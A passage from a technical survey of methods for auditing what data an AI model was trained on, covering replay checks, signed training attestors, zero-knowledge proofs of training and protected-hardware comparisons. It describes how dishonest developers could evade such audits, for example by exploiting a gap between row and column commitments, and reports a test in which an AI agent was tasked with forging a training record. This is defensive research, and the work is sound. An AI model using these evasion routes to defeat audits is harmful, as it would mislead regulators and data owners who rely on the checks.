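Retraining a segment from the same checkpoint on the same data usually gives slightly different weights because, as with replayed answers, the numbers are not always added in the same order. The order can change even on one machine, because machine-learning software often measures the speed of several versions of a calculation just before a run and uses the fastest.

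Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these differences by repeating single training steps. The table shows the largest distance between the original and repeated weights for a small image classifier, with two models of graphics card.

| Automatic choice of calculation | Same model of card | Different model of card |
|---|---|---|
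| On | About 10⁻⁸ | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Off | 0 | About 10⁻⁶ |

Turning off the automatic choice makes replay exact on the same hardware and software, but in this test it made results differ more between cards. Low-precision training is faster but could increase the error about a thousandfold. The models had at most 5.7 million weights, so these figures are a poor guide to the errors in a large language model.

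An auditor therefore has trouble choosing a tolerance. If it replays a step on its own card and sets the tolerance at the error it sees, about 10⁻⁸, it will reject an honest developer that used the other card. A tolerance that accepts both cards has to be 10 to 100 times looser. Suliman and colleagues also tested existing ways of forging a training record. The forgeries usually produced far larger errors than honest replay, though the gap was smaller in low-precision training.

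Optimistic verifiable training removes the variation instead of tolerating it. Both parties compute with extra digits and round the results at agreed points, so most small differences disappear. Two chips can still round differently when a value lies almost halfway between two rounded ones. For example, 0.12344999 on one chip rounds to 0.1234, while 0.12345001 on another rounds to 0.1235. The developer records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor follows the record where its own value is also close to halfway. If the developer trained as claimed, the two runs then agree exactly. The parties can therefore compare hashes of their checkpoints and, if any differ, find the first one that does. The scheme is "optimistic" because the auditor accepts the result unless a check finds a problem.

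The rounding record can be very large. *OVIG* estimates that, for one fine-tuning task, this approach adds 4.75 times as much computation as its own method and requires about 1,149 times as much storage and data transfer. Much of the difference is because the record must cover calculations throughout the model, even if training changes only a small part of it.

### Comparing gradients

*OVIG* allows for differences between honest runs and measures their size before training starts. It is designed for a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model. The company publishes the starting model, the data, the settings and a limit on acceptable differences. The contractor saves a checkpoint every s steps and commits to all of them in a Merkle tree. A random draw chooses which intervals a committee of checkers will replay only after the contractor has committed.

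For each chosen interval, the committee has two versions of the final weights, the contractor's and its own. It runs the same batch of data through both and computes their gradients, the numbers that specify how training would change each weight next. It then compares the differences between the gradients with limits at many percentiles. For instance, half of the differences must be below one limit and 90% below another. This works better than measuring one overall distance, which can hide a large change to a few numbers. The limits come from honest runs on ten models of graphics processor, multiplied by three for safety.

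In the tests, the committee detected every interval in which the contractor skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, secretly calculated at lower precision or altered the input. In a harder test, the contractor knew the limits and pushed the model towards wrong answers as strongly as they allowed. Under the gradient limits, it changed none of 100 chosen answers from Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, compared with 86 without any checks.

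The same attack shows how much a looser tolerance can hide. A check on the overall distance between weights stopped the attack on Qwen3-4B when the committee replayed one step at a time, but when it replayed intervals of 2,000 steps, the contractor could change all 100 answers. A memorisation test like that of Choi and colleagues made no difference to the attack, but the comparison left out their retraining step, so it doesn't show that their full protocol would fail.

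Saving checkpoints at long intervals keeps storage manageable. For a modelled run of a million steps, checkpoints would take about 91 tebibytes if saved at every step, but about 46 gibibytes if saved every 2,000 steps. With five checkers each replaying 5% of the run, verification adds 14.3% to the total computation. These figures are for a run that trains only 24.9 million of the model's four billion weights. Checkpoints of all the weights would take about 160 times as much space.

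Honest contractors occasionally fail the audit. When the researchers used limits from one dataset to check training on another, up to 1.1% of honest intervals exceeded them. The 5% audit covers 25 intervals, all of which must pass, so at that rate an honest contractor would fail about one audit in four if those failures were independent. Limits measured on the right dataset should make this much rarer. The method also assumes that most of the committee is honest, and it doesn't keep the data private. It suits a customer checking a contractor better than a regulator checking a company with secret data.

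### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) proposes moving the replay to the developer's own machine. A program called the attestor runs alongside training, records every update (the change to the weights after one batch) and repeats a few of them. The auditor later checks the signed record on an ordinary processor, without retraining. Because the replay uses the same machine and the same compiled program, it largely avoids differences between chips.

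The attestor handles each update as follows:

1. Before the update, it records a short sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimiser state (running averages that many training methods keep in addition to the weights) and hashes of the batch.
2. After the update, it records the sketch of the weights and the hash of the optimiser state again.
3. It hashes these entries with the preceding record and a number used only for this run. The result decides whether to check the update. In the tests, this happened 1% of the time.
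4. If the draw selects the update, the attestor repeats it from the saved starting state and compares the results.

Because the draw comes after the entries are fixed, the developer can't cheat only on updates that the attestor won't check. Each update must also start from the state where the previous one ended, so the developer can't add training between updates.

The records form a signed chain. Each contains a hash of the previous record, a signature, and the public key for the next signature. The attestor uses each signing key only once. Unlike Xu and colleagues' hash chain, this one prevents a developer from rewriting old records without the attestor's keys.

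The first record contains hashes of the starting state and of the program that performs the updates. The attestor also measures the size of that program, because a developer could otherwise hide a dataset inside it while declaring harmless batches.

#### The weight sketch

Saving all the weights after every update would take too much time and space. Instead, the attestor multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with far fewer columns to get a smaller "sketch", then hashes the sketch. For example, a row of four weights, (3, 1, 4, 2), multiplied by the column (½, ½, ½, ½) gives a sketch of 5. Changing the 4 to a 5 changes the sketch to 5.5. To keep the sketch the same, a developer would have to change at least two weights, such as by also reducing the 2 to a 1.

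If the sketch uses l random columns, any change to a row that it misses must alter at least l + 1 weights. For a row of 4,096 weights and a sketch that keeps 1% as many numbers, l is 41, so the change must alter at least 42 weights. When the attestor repeats an update, it also compares one weight chosen at random, which gives it some chance of finding a change that the sketch missed.

The mathematical guarantee is weak. Liu and Sharma prove that a wrong update is detected with probability at least about pG/N, where p is the chance of a check, G is the smallest number of weights a hidden change can alter, and N is the total number of weights. With p = 0.01, G = 42 and N = 2.02 billion, the guaranteed chance of detection is only about two in ten billion.

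The measured results are far better, because training on undeclared data normally changes weights throughout the model and so changes the sketch. Liu and Sharma also tried to change how a finished model of 100 million weights answered chosen texts without changing its sketch. The sketch revealed the alteration in every model they reported.

#### Asking whether a text was used

The record lets an auditor ask whether a particular text was in the training data. For every run of L consecutive tokens in a batch, the attestor computes

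h = t₁a^(L−1) + t₂a^(L−2) + … + t_L (mod p),

where t₁ to t_L are the tokens, a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. The auditor computes the same hashes for its own text and searches for them. A match indicates that the developer declared the text. If there is no match, the text was not in any declared batch, and the replay provides evidence that there were no undeclared ones.

Like other exact matching, a check that a text is absent would miss a copy with one word changed in every run of L tokens. It also covers only the recorded training, so if the run started from an existing model, that model may already have been trained on the text.

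The hashes may reveal much more than the answer to a query. Neighbouring runs share all but two tokens, so multiplying one hash by a and subtracting the result from the next hash leaves an equation with only two unknowns. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion possible pairs, which a computer can search quickly. Anyone with the record and the values of a and p could therefore probably reconstruct the training text, unless something else protects the hashes. The system's public website makes this harder by storing the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that doesn't keep their order. But whoever checks the full record still receives the hashes in order.

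#### Detection and cost

With 1% of updates checked, the system detected added, removed and substituted text almost every time, provided there was at least as much of it as earlier research found sufficient to plant harmful behaviour in a model. Liu and Sharma spread the altered text evenly across training. A developer could avoid detection more easily by concentrating it in fewer updates. The random checks would miss all of 300 altered updates about 5% of the time, but they would miss a single one 99% of the time. Small additions therefore remain a problem, although one update can hold only a limited amount of text.

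The tests covered models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. For the largest, with 2.02 billion weights split between two chips, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The attestor saves time by copying the optimiser state to ordinary memory while the chip is busy, and it waits for the copy only if it has to repeat the update. The overhead for a leading model trained on thousands of chips is unknown. The auditor's work is light compared with the attestor's, because the auditor can check the record as it arrives without storing all of it.

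### Trust in the attestor

The attestor runs on a machine that the developer controls, so the system's security depends on keeping the developer from breaking into the attestor. A developer who extracted the attestor's keys could sign a record of training that never happened, and the auditor's checks would pass.

The proofs assume that a cryptographic method ties the attestor to the rest of the software. The usable version relies instead on white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that its secret keys are hard to find even for someone who can read the code. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot imitate the attestor, copy its code elsewhere or modify it without spoiling the record. The attestor must also run in the same Python process as the developer's training code. It checks for tampering with the functions it uses, but Liu and Sharma call this protection "best-effort".

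To test the design, Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent running Kimi K3 a copy of the software and asked it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. This is modest evidence, since a company with a valuable secret could employ specialists for months. Liu and Sharma had no professional security audit and do not claim that the scrambling is completely secure. The current version is probably good enough for researchers comparing their results on a public leaderboard, which is its main purpose, but not for a regulator investigating a company that expects to gain from cheating.

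Running the attestor in a trusted execution environment would be an improvement, though the auditor would then have to trust the chip's maker. A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove the need to trust either the attestor or the chip's maker, but it takes much more computation.

| | Choi and colleagues | *OVIG* | Liu and Sharma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who repeats parts of training | The auditor | A committee | A program on the developer's machine |
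| What the checker receives | Data, code and all checkpoints | Data, settings and selected checkpoints | Starting state, final weights and hashes of the data |
| Reported extra cost | 1.3%, without retraining | 14.3%, with a 5% audit | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Main assumption | The auditor keeps the material secret | Most of the committee is honest | The developer can't break the attestor |

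None of the three is ready for a developer that wants to hide both its data and its weights. Liu and Sharma come closest, but their auditor still needs the final weights to check that they match the record. That step could also run in a trusted execution environment.

### Evidence from the finished model

All these methods need the developer's cooperation from the start of training. Membership inference can work after training and without a transcript. In its simplest form, the auditor measures how well the model predicts a document's text and treats an unusually good prediction as a sign that the model was trained on it. If the document isn't on the developer's list, this can give the auditor a reason to question its absence.

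The test's rate of false accusations is hard to measure. The auditor would have to know how well the same model would have predicted the text without training on it, which requires repeating the training with the text left out. A common substitute is a set of texts that the model can't have been trained on, such as articles published after training ended. But newer articles also differ in subject and vocabulary, so the model may predict them less well for that reason alone. A model may also predict a text well without having trained on it, because other documents quote it or because it is full of stock phrases. An error rate measured on one set of texts may therefore be wrong for the text in dispute.

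Planting randomly chosen text avoids this problem. Suppose a data supplier writes 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in its data. If the developer never used that data, the chosen string has a one in 1,000 chance of being the one the model predicts best. An auditor that accuses the developer only when the model predicts the chosen string best therefore has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. However, the method works only for data that the supplier marked before training.

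## Zero-knowledge proofs that the listed data produced the weights

The replay methods need either a checker who sees the training data or a program that the developer can't break into. A zero-knowledge proof of training needs neither, but producing one takes far more computation than the training itself.

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) sets out what such a proof should establish. The developer publishes separate commitments to a dataset D and to the weights W. It then proves that it holds the committed data and weights, and that a stated training procedure produces W from D. The auditor receives the proof, the commitments and a description of the procedure, including the architecture, learning rate and number of steps.

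Later proofs can use the same commitments. If the developer uses a Merkle proof to show that d3 is in D, the auditor knows that d3 was part of the data that produced W. A proof of inference can also show that a particular answer came from W.

This kind of proof makes unlisted data harder to hide than a spot check does, because it covers every change to the weights. If the developer also trained on d7, the listed data alone would produce different weights, and the developer could not complete the proof. As with replay, the starting weights must come from a public model or public random numbers so that the developer cannot choose them freely.

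### The equations behind one training step

Most of these proof systems work with whole numbers, which they can add and multiply but not divide. Training uses fractions, so the developer converts every number to fixed-point form by multiplying it by a scale factor and rounding the result. The method below comes from ZKAUDIT, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built to audit hidden data and models.

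Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w · x for an input x. The weight is 0.503, the input is 1.234, the correct answer is 0.400 and the learning rate is 0.01. With a scale factor of 1,000, the developer stores these as 503, 1,234, 400 and 10. A training step lowers the weight by the learning rate times the error times the input.

| Calculation | Exact result | Stored as | Equation to check |
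|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: 503 × 1,234 / 1,000 | 620.702 | 621 | 2 × 620,702 + 1,000 = 2,000 × 621 + 404 |
| Error: 621 − 400 | 221 | 221 | 621 − 400 = 221 |
| Gradient: 221 × 1,234 / 1,000 | 272.714 | 273 | 2 × 272,714 + 1,000 = 2,000 × 273 + 428 |
| Change: 10 × 273 / 1,000 | 2.73 | 3 | 2 × 2,730 + 1,000 = 2,000 × 3 + 460 |
| New weight: 503 − 3 | 500 | 500 | 503 − 3 = 500 |

The three longer equations replace division. To show that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, the developer supplies b and a remainder r, and the proof shows that

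2a + c = 2cb + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

Without the limit on r, the developer could claim a prediction of 600 with a remainder of 42,404, and the first equation would still balance. The proof system enforces the limit by looking values up in a table of allowed numbers.

Rounding errors matter more when training a model than when using it to answer questions, because each change to a weight is small. Here the exact change is about 0.0027. Rounding to the nearest unit gives 0.003, while dropping the fraction at every stage would give 0.002. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that rounding to the nearest unit improved accuracy by up to 11%.

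Other operations need their own equations. To show that c is the larger of a and b, the developer proves that (c − a)(c − b) = 0 and that neither c − a nor c − b is negative. Softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, is harder because it divides each number by the total. With a scale factor of 1,000, if two numbers are stored as 500 and 1,000, dividing them by 1,500 and rounding gives 0 and 1 instead of 333 and 667. The developer avoids this by multiplying each number by the scale factor again before dividing.

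A real network produces a huge number of these equations. The developer fills in a table with all the values and proves, without revealing the table, that every equation holds.

Greater precision makes the proof slower to generate because it requires larger lookup tables. Proving one training step on one image with a version of the image classifier MobileNet v2 took 47.5 seconds at a scale factor of 4,096. The time nearly doubled with each doubling of the scale factor, reaching 328.3 seconds at 32,768. Checking the proof took about ten milliseconds in every case.

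Fixed-point training gives slightly different weights from ordinary training, so a developer can't train a model in the usual way and then use ZKAUDIT to prove where its weights came from. The developer has to release the fixed-point model instead. Fixed-point training caused little or no loss of accuracy in the tests, but the models were small.

### From one step to a whole run

A proof of one step links a commitment to the old weights with a commitment to the new ones. The auditor checks that each step starts from the commitment where the previous step ended. In the example, the next step would have to start from 500. ZKAUDIT covers a whole run as follows:

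1. The developer commits to every training example and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. Public random numbers decide the order in which training uses the examples, so the developer can't pick an order that steers the model.
3. The developer proves the training steps one batch at a time.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

Anyone can then send the developer an audit function, a program that takes the data and weights as input. One function might search the data for a copyrighted work, and another might test whether a recommender system hides certain posts. The developer runs the function and publishes the answer with a proof that it used the committed data and weights. The auditor still learns the model's architecture, which some developers would consider a trade secret.

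In ZKAUDIT, the number of proofs grows with the number of training steps. Kaizen, a system for deep neural networks, instead folds each step's proof into a single running proof. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Kaizen's proof for an image classifier with ten million weights is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of training steps.

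### What the proofs cost

Garg and colleagues' own system covers logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature of a record by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability. They tested it on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about four gigabytes of data. Ordinary training took roughly one second, while the proof took 4,208 seconds (about 70 minutes), not counting a preparation stage that they didn't time.

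Most of that time (3,690 seconds) was spent checking the dataset, and the developer can reuse those checks if it trains another model on the same data. The proof was under 350 megabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the dataset. Memory had been a problem for earlier methods, and one ran out of memory with only 2,000 records. Garg and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the record of the computation from storage in pieces.

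Proving a training step takes much longer for deep networks. Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove one step on 16 images. One pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 3,125 steps, so proving the steps one after another would take about a month. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of a full audit as low as $108 for an image classifier and $10 for a simple recommender system.

For language models, these proofs have so far been practical only for fine-tuning with adapters, where training changes a small set of extra weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* claims that proving each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds with 2,048 tokens of text, so 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. The final proof is four to six megabytes. The method can also enforce quotas on the data used in each pass and hide which examples went into each batch. The approximations needed for the proof raised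 the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%, making it slightly worse at predicting text. Nobody appears to have confirmed these results independently. The proof starts from a public model, so it doesn't cover the data used to train that model.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that VeriLoRA, another system for fine-tuning with adapters, takes about 250 seconds to prove one step for a larger model, with 13 billion weights.

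| System | What the developer proves | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression on 262,144 records | About 70 minutes | About 27 seconds |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | One step on one image | 48 to 328 seconds | 10 milliseconds |
| Kaizen | One step on 16 images, ten million weights | 15 minutes | 130 milliseconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of adapter training | 17 to 31 seconds | Under 200 milliseconds |
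| VeriLoRA | One step of adapter training, 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds | Not stated |

Some faster systems prove less. Sharma describes one that takes under 3.3 seconds with models of up to eight billion weights. It ties a model's answers to an authorised collection of datasets, but it doesn't check the training steps and can't show whether a particular record was in the data.

Leading developers train at a much larger scale. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 chips, and frontier training runs can have millions of steps. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving a million steps would take one chip about eight years, and that is for adapters on a model one-thirtieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A developer could divide the steps among many chips, but the total computation would be the same. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training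 run would multiply its cost by around 500,000, so a $100 million run would need $50 trillion of computation.

### A proposal for frontier models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this estimate reflects how existing systems work, not a limit on zero-knowledge proofs in general. Their design, published in June 2026, proves random samples of the training instead of all of it:

1. The developer commits to its dataset, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
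2. The auditor picks documents at random from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the description.
3. During the main run, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. Devices attached to the network hash the traffic between machines.
4. The auditor chooses a step and some random entries in its results. The developer repeats the calculation and proves that those entries are correct and agree with the earlier hashes.

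The network devices are included because all the other evidence comes from the developer, which could otherwise invent a consistent record of training that never took place. In the strongest version, the auditor owns the devices.

Unlike the earlier systems, this one would check floating-point arithmetic directly. The developer could therefore train its model almost normally, though its chips would have to produce exactly the same results every time. The proof splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, then checks the rounding that the chip performed. Each multiplication and addition requires about 90 constraints.

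Sampling greatly reduces the number of constraints needed. Checking every entry in one of the matrix multiplications in one layer of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints, while a sampled check of an entire training step takes about half as many. The sampled check tests 4,605 entries in most of the matrices. If 1% of a matrix's entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about one in 10²⁰, but if only one in a million is wrong, the sample has less than a 0.5% chance of including any of them.

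Proving even one sampled step would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours, or some 7,400 chip-hours, by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures. Checking 1% of a million steps this way would take 74 million chip-hours, several times the roughly ten million they assume for the whole training run. The auditor would therefore have to rely mainly on smaller checks, such as checking one result from one layer. A developer that used undeclared data in only a few steps would probably escape detection, as it would under the replay methods.

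The design could also enforce limits during training. For example, each proof could include a running total of the computation used, and the developer could not produce a valid proof once the total passed a declared maximum. A similar method could estimate how much of the dataset a public classifier flags as harmful.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. These are projections for a system that nobody has built. They list 13 unsolved problems:

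| Area | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A cheaper way to check floating-point matrix multiplication; fewer constraints per multiplication; a proof of backpropagation, the calculation of gradients, for a model with at least a million weights |
| Repeatable results | Exact repetition of the attention layers' gradient calculations with under 5% extra time, compared with 23% to 82% now; a common way to describe how different chips round numbers |
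| Hardware | An open network device that can hash 400 gigabits a second; a fixed way to match network traffic to the model's numbers; a way to observe traffic inside each machine; a test that separates hardware faults from cheating |
| Wider coverage | Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token; reinforcement learning; training across several data centres |
| Software | A converter from ordinary training code to the committed description |

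The proof of backpropagation is the riskiest part. Nobody has produced one for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use, and failure would mean redesigning the protocol. Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are also serious omissions, since both are increasingly important to the most capable models.

Hardware faults could cause disputes even if everything else worked. Chips occasionally produce wrong numbers without warning, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size. Such a fault could make an honest developer fail a check, and a dishonest developer could blame a failed check on faults.

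### Matching a bank's records with a trainer's

Sharma's July 2026 master's thesis at TU Delft is the published design that comes closest to matching two inventories privately while also covering training. In its main example, a bank suspects that a financial technology company trained a credit model on stolen customer records. The bank can't show its records to an auditor without risking another privacy violation, and the company wants to keep its own dataset secret. The model's weights are public.

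1. Before training, the bank publishes a commitment to its records in the form of a zero-knowledge set.
2. The company publishes commitments to its own dataset, also before training.
3. After training, the company sends the auditor a proof for each training step.
4. The bank reads the company's commitments to individual records and proves, for each one, whether that record is in the bank's set.
5. The auditor checks both sets of proofs and learns which of the company's records also belong to the bank.

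The matching works because a record's commitment depends only on its contents, so the bank and the company get the same 48-byte value for the same record. Salt would prevent this matching, and the commitments have none, so other people with copies of the stolen data could also look for those records among the company's published values.

#### How the auditor checks the training

The design covers linear and logistic regression. To find out how much to change the weight for feature j, the company adds up a value for each record:

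gⱼ = Σ sᵢ · eᵢ · xᵢⱼ.

Here xᵢⱼ is record i's value for the feature, eᵢ is the model's error on that record, and sᵢ is 1 if the record is in the current batch and 0 otherwise. A method called sumcheck lets the auditor verify the total without seeing the individual terms. Each round halves the number of terms, so 256 records take eight rounds. The last step compares the result with the company's commitments at a random point, where a false total would almost certainly fail. Random masks hide the batch and the errors.

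Sharma found and fixed a flaw in the check for linear regression. The check had not confirmed that each error eᵢ equalled the prediction minus the correct answer. A company could have committed to false errors and still passed, even though the rest of the arithmetic was correct.

For logistic regression, the proof replaces the curve that turns a score z into a probability with the simpler formula ½ + z/4 − z³/48. The formula is accurate for small scores, giving 0.729 instead of 0.731 at z = 1, but at z = 4 it gives 0.17 instead of 0.98. A valid proof shows that the company used this formula, which could produce a different model from ordinary logistic regression if the scores are large.

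#### Measurements

Sharma tested the design on a public dataset of credit card clients in Taiwan. With 256 records of 23 features, proving one training step took about three seconds and produced a proof of about 80 kilobytes. The auditor checked it in about half a second. Each proof that a record belonged to the bank added about 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds of checking, regardless of the size of the dataset. Proofs that a record did not belong took about 11.5 milliseconds to check.

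These tests are tiny by modern AI standards. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of records in the dataset, even if each batch is small, because the proof covers the whole dataset to hide which records are in the batch. For all 30,000 clients in the public dataset, each step would take about six minutes, and 1,000 steps would take about four days. The step proofs would total more than 80 megabytes because the design, unlike Kaizen, doesn't fold them into one.

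In a separate test, Sharma ran the complete audit on 4,096 records with eight features. Between 5% and 100% of the company's records came from the bank, and the auditor classified every record correctly. Sharma did not try any forged proofs, so the test shows only that the system gives the right answer when everyone is honest.

#### The gap between the two commitments

The company has to commit to its data twice. The training proof uses one commitment for each column of the table, such as every client's age, while the matching uses one for each row, which is a single client's record. The protocol doesn't prove that the columns and rows come from the same table, and Sharma explicitly assumes that they do.

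A dishonest company could easily exploit this. Suppose the stolen records are (2, 5) and (3, 7). The company commits to the columns (2, 3) and (5, 7) and trains on them. It commits to two harmless records, (1, 4) and (6, 8), as the rows. The training proof passes because it uses only the columns. The bank then correctly proves that neither row is in its set, and the auditor clears a model trained entirely on stolen data.

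Despite this gap, a match is useful evidence because the company has committed to a record that the bank also holds. But if the auditor finds no match, the result is worthless against a company willing to cheat. Sharma calls a proof linking the two commitments the highest priority for future work.

ZKAUDIT avoids this gap by using the same committed data for the training proof and the audit. But whoever requests the audit must give the developer the audit function, so a bank that wrote its records into the function would reveal them to the company it suspects. Sharma's design keeps the bank's records secret because the bank produces the matching proofs itself.

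The prototype has another weakness that would be easier to fix. The software generates the secret setup number for its KZG commitments from fixed text, so anyone with the code could recover the number and forge proofs. A real system would need a setup ceremony with many participants. ZKAUDIT can use an existing ceremony with more than 75 participants, which is secure if at least one of them was honest.

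The design also requires the company to commit to its dataset before training starts. A company that had stolen the records would have little reason to do so. The method would work better where a licence or a regulator already requires every trainer to publish commitments.

### Honest training on misdescribed data

A proof of training shows that the committed data produced the weights, but not that the developer described the data truthfully. In the scheme from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, for example, a developer could label a pirated book as licensed before committing to the data, and the proof would still be valid. Sharma points out that with earlier proofs of training, a company could commit to stolen records, train on them correctly and prove it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues warn that ZKAUDIT doesn't protect against data poisoning, where someone adds examples designed to make the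 model misbehave.

The proof also covers only one model. A developer could prove that it trained W on an acceptable dataset, then train a second model on d7 and serve that one to customers. Proofs of inference would expose the switch if customers demanded them, but would not reveal a second model that the developer used only internally. The network devices in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proposal would help only if the developer trained the second model on machines connected to them.

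A developer could even train a hidden model on forbidden books, use it to generate a million new documents, and train W on those. The developer could then truthfully prove that W came from the listed documents, and the list would include none of the forbidden books.

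## False inputs and missing entries

A comparison protocol compares only the records that the parties enter. In the earlier example, a developer that trained on d7 could enter a list without it, even in a protocol secure against malicious parties. If the developer also used a document on neither list, such as d8, the two lists can match exactly even though both are incomplete.

To catch a false list, the auditor needs a record that the developer made earlier and can no longer change. To find a missing entry, it needs evidence from outside both lists, such as the network traffic and electricity use of the machines that trained the model.

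### Checking a list against an earlier commitment

Arc, the system by Lycklama and colleagues, is meant for organisations such as banks that train a model together without showing each other their data. It ties an audit to earlier events through a receipt, which the system creates in training, extends when the model gives an answer, and checks in the audit:

1. **Training.** Each data owner commits to its dataset, and the computers running the training check that the data they received fits the commitment. They commit to the finished model and to the random numbers used in training. The data owners then sign the whole set of commitments.
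2. **Inference.** When a customer gets an answer from the model, the system adds commitments to the question and the answer. The customer keeps the receipt.
3. **Audit.** The customer submits the receipt. The auditing computers check its signatures, starting with the latest, and then check that every party has entered the data or model it committed to. Only then do they run the audit.

If an input doesn't match its commitment, the audit stops and identifies the party that supplied the input. An honest customer would have refused an invalid receipt, so whoever entered the data must be at fault.

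The customer's copy is especially important when one company owns the data, trains the model and serves it. Until an outsider holds a receipt, that company could replace both the dataset and the model, as long as the new model was trained on the new dataset.

The auditing computers have to check a large secret dataset against a short commitment. They could recompute a hash of the dataset while it stays hidden, but hash functions are slow to run this way. Arc instead treats the numbers in the dataset as the coefficients of a polynomial,

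g(z) = x₁z + x₂z² + … + x_d z^d,

and the data owner commits to g with a formula such as KZG. At the audit, the parties pick a random number β, compute g(β) from the data entered, and ask the owner to prove that the committed polynomial has the same value at β.

Suppose a developer committed to the numbers 2, 5 and 3 but enters 2, 5 and 4. If β is 10, the entered data gives 4,520 and the committed data gives 3,520, so the proof fails. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than d points. Arc chooses β from about 2²⁵² numbers, so a false dataset of a billion numbers would pass with probability at most about 2⁻²²². The value g(β) reveals a little about the data, so the owner hides it by adding a random number, which the owner has also committed to.

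The table shows the resources needed for one pass through the training data, on a fast local network with semi-honest parties. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the figures for BERT, a small language model.

| Model | Private training | Added by Arc | Added by recomputing hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3,000 weights | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds |
| Image classifier, 431,000 weights | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours |
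| Image classifier, 3.9 million weights | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours |
| BERT, 85 million weights | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days |

The receipt is 496 bytes after training and 720 bytes after an answer, whatever the size of the data or model. For a single answer, the checks take at least ten times as long as the private computation, but still only seconds or a few minutes.

The consistency check therefore takes little computation, but private training takes a lot. A developer can train in the ordinary way, but Arc then requires a zero-knowledge proof of training, with the overhead described in the previous section. Two parties who only want to compare lists need neither private training nor a proof of training. They could attach Arc's check to a comparison that runs on secret-shared data, where each computer holds a random-looking part of every number. The fastest PSI protocols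 don't work on data in this form, so the comparison would be slower than with those protocols.

A developer could also pass a check on one dataset and then train on another. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, consider a developer that has to show, for example, that its data includes a required proportion of women. They have two servers check the proportion and train the model on the same secret-shared data, so the developer can't swap datasets in between. The servers must belong to companies that don't collude.

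### Comparing lists inside protected hardware

With a trusted execution environment, both lists can go into one machine that neither party can look inside. The parties rely on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it is running. A comparison could work as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a comparison program and publish its code and build instructions. Each works out the hash the finished program should have.
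2. The machine starts the program in the protected environment. The hardware hashes the firmware and the program, then signs these measurements with a key that is built to be impossible to extract.
3. The program creates a new encryption key, and the signed statement includes its public half.
4. Each party checks the measurements and the signature, then encrypts its list with that key and sends it.
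5. The program checks each list against that party's earlier commitment and stops if either check fails. Otherwise, it compares the lists and releases the agreed result.
6. The hardware signs a final statement that ties the result to the program and to both commitments.

The fifth step prevents the developer from entering a different list from the one it committed to and still receiving a valid signature on the result. The committed list may itself have been false from the start.

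The program works on unencrypted lists inside the environment, so it can use any matching rule, including the near-duplicate methods that are slow or leak information in cryptographic protocols.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that tests a model instead of comparing lists. The developer's model and the auditor's test questions enter the environment encrypted. The hardware signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and the statement is stored in a public log. When someone later uses the model, a second environment checks that the model's weights have the audited hash before answering.

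The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with the model's weights rounded to four bits to save memory. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics processor. The price per 100,000 tokens was $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an unprotected ordinary processor and $0.12 on the graphics processor. Working without a graphics processor therefore raised the price about 22 times, and adding protection roughly doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times on a graphics processor that supports protection. Comparing lists is mostly hashing and sorting, so the lack of a graphics processor would matter much less, although long lists might not fit in the protected memory.

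One part of the design would let the auditor check that one of the two weight files in the earlier example, W and W′, is a rounded copy of the other, without taking the developer's word for it. The developer loads the full-precision model, the environment rounds it, and the hardware signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions.

Agentic Witnessing, another protocol that relies on protected hardware, has a language model read private files and answer questions about them. It limits leaks by allowing only the answers "true", "false", "unsure" and "error".

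#### Trust in the chip maker

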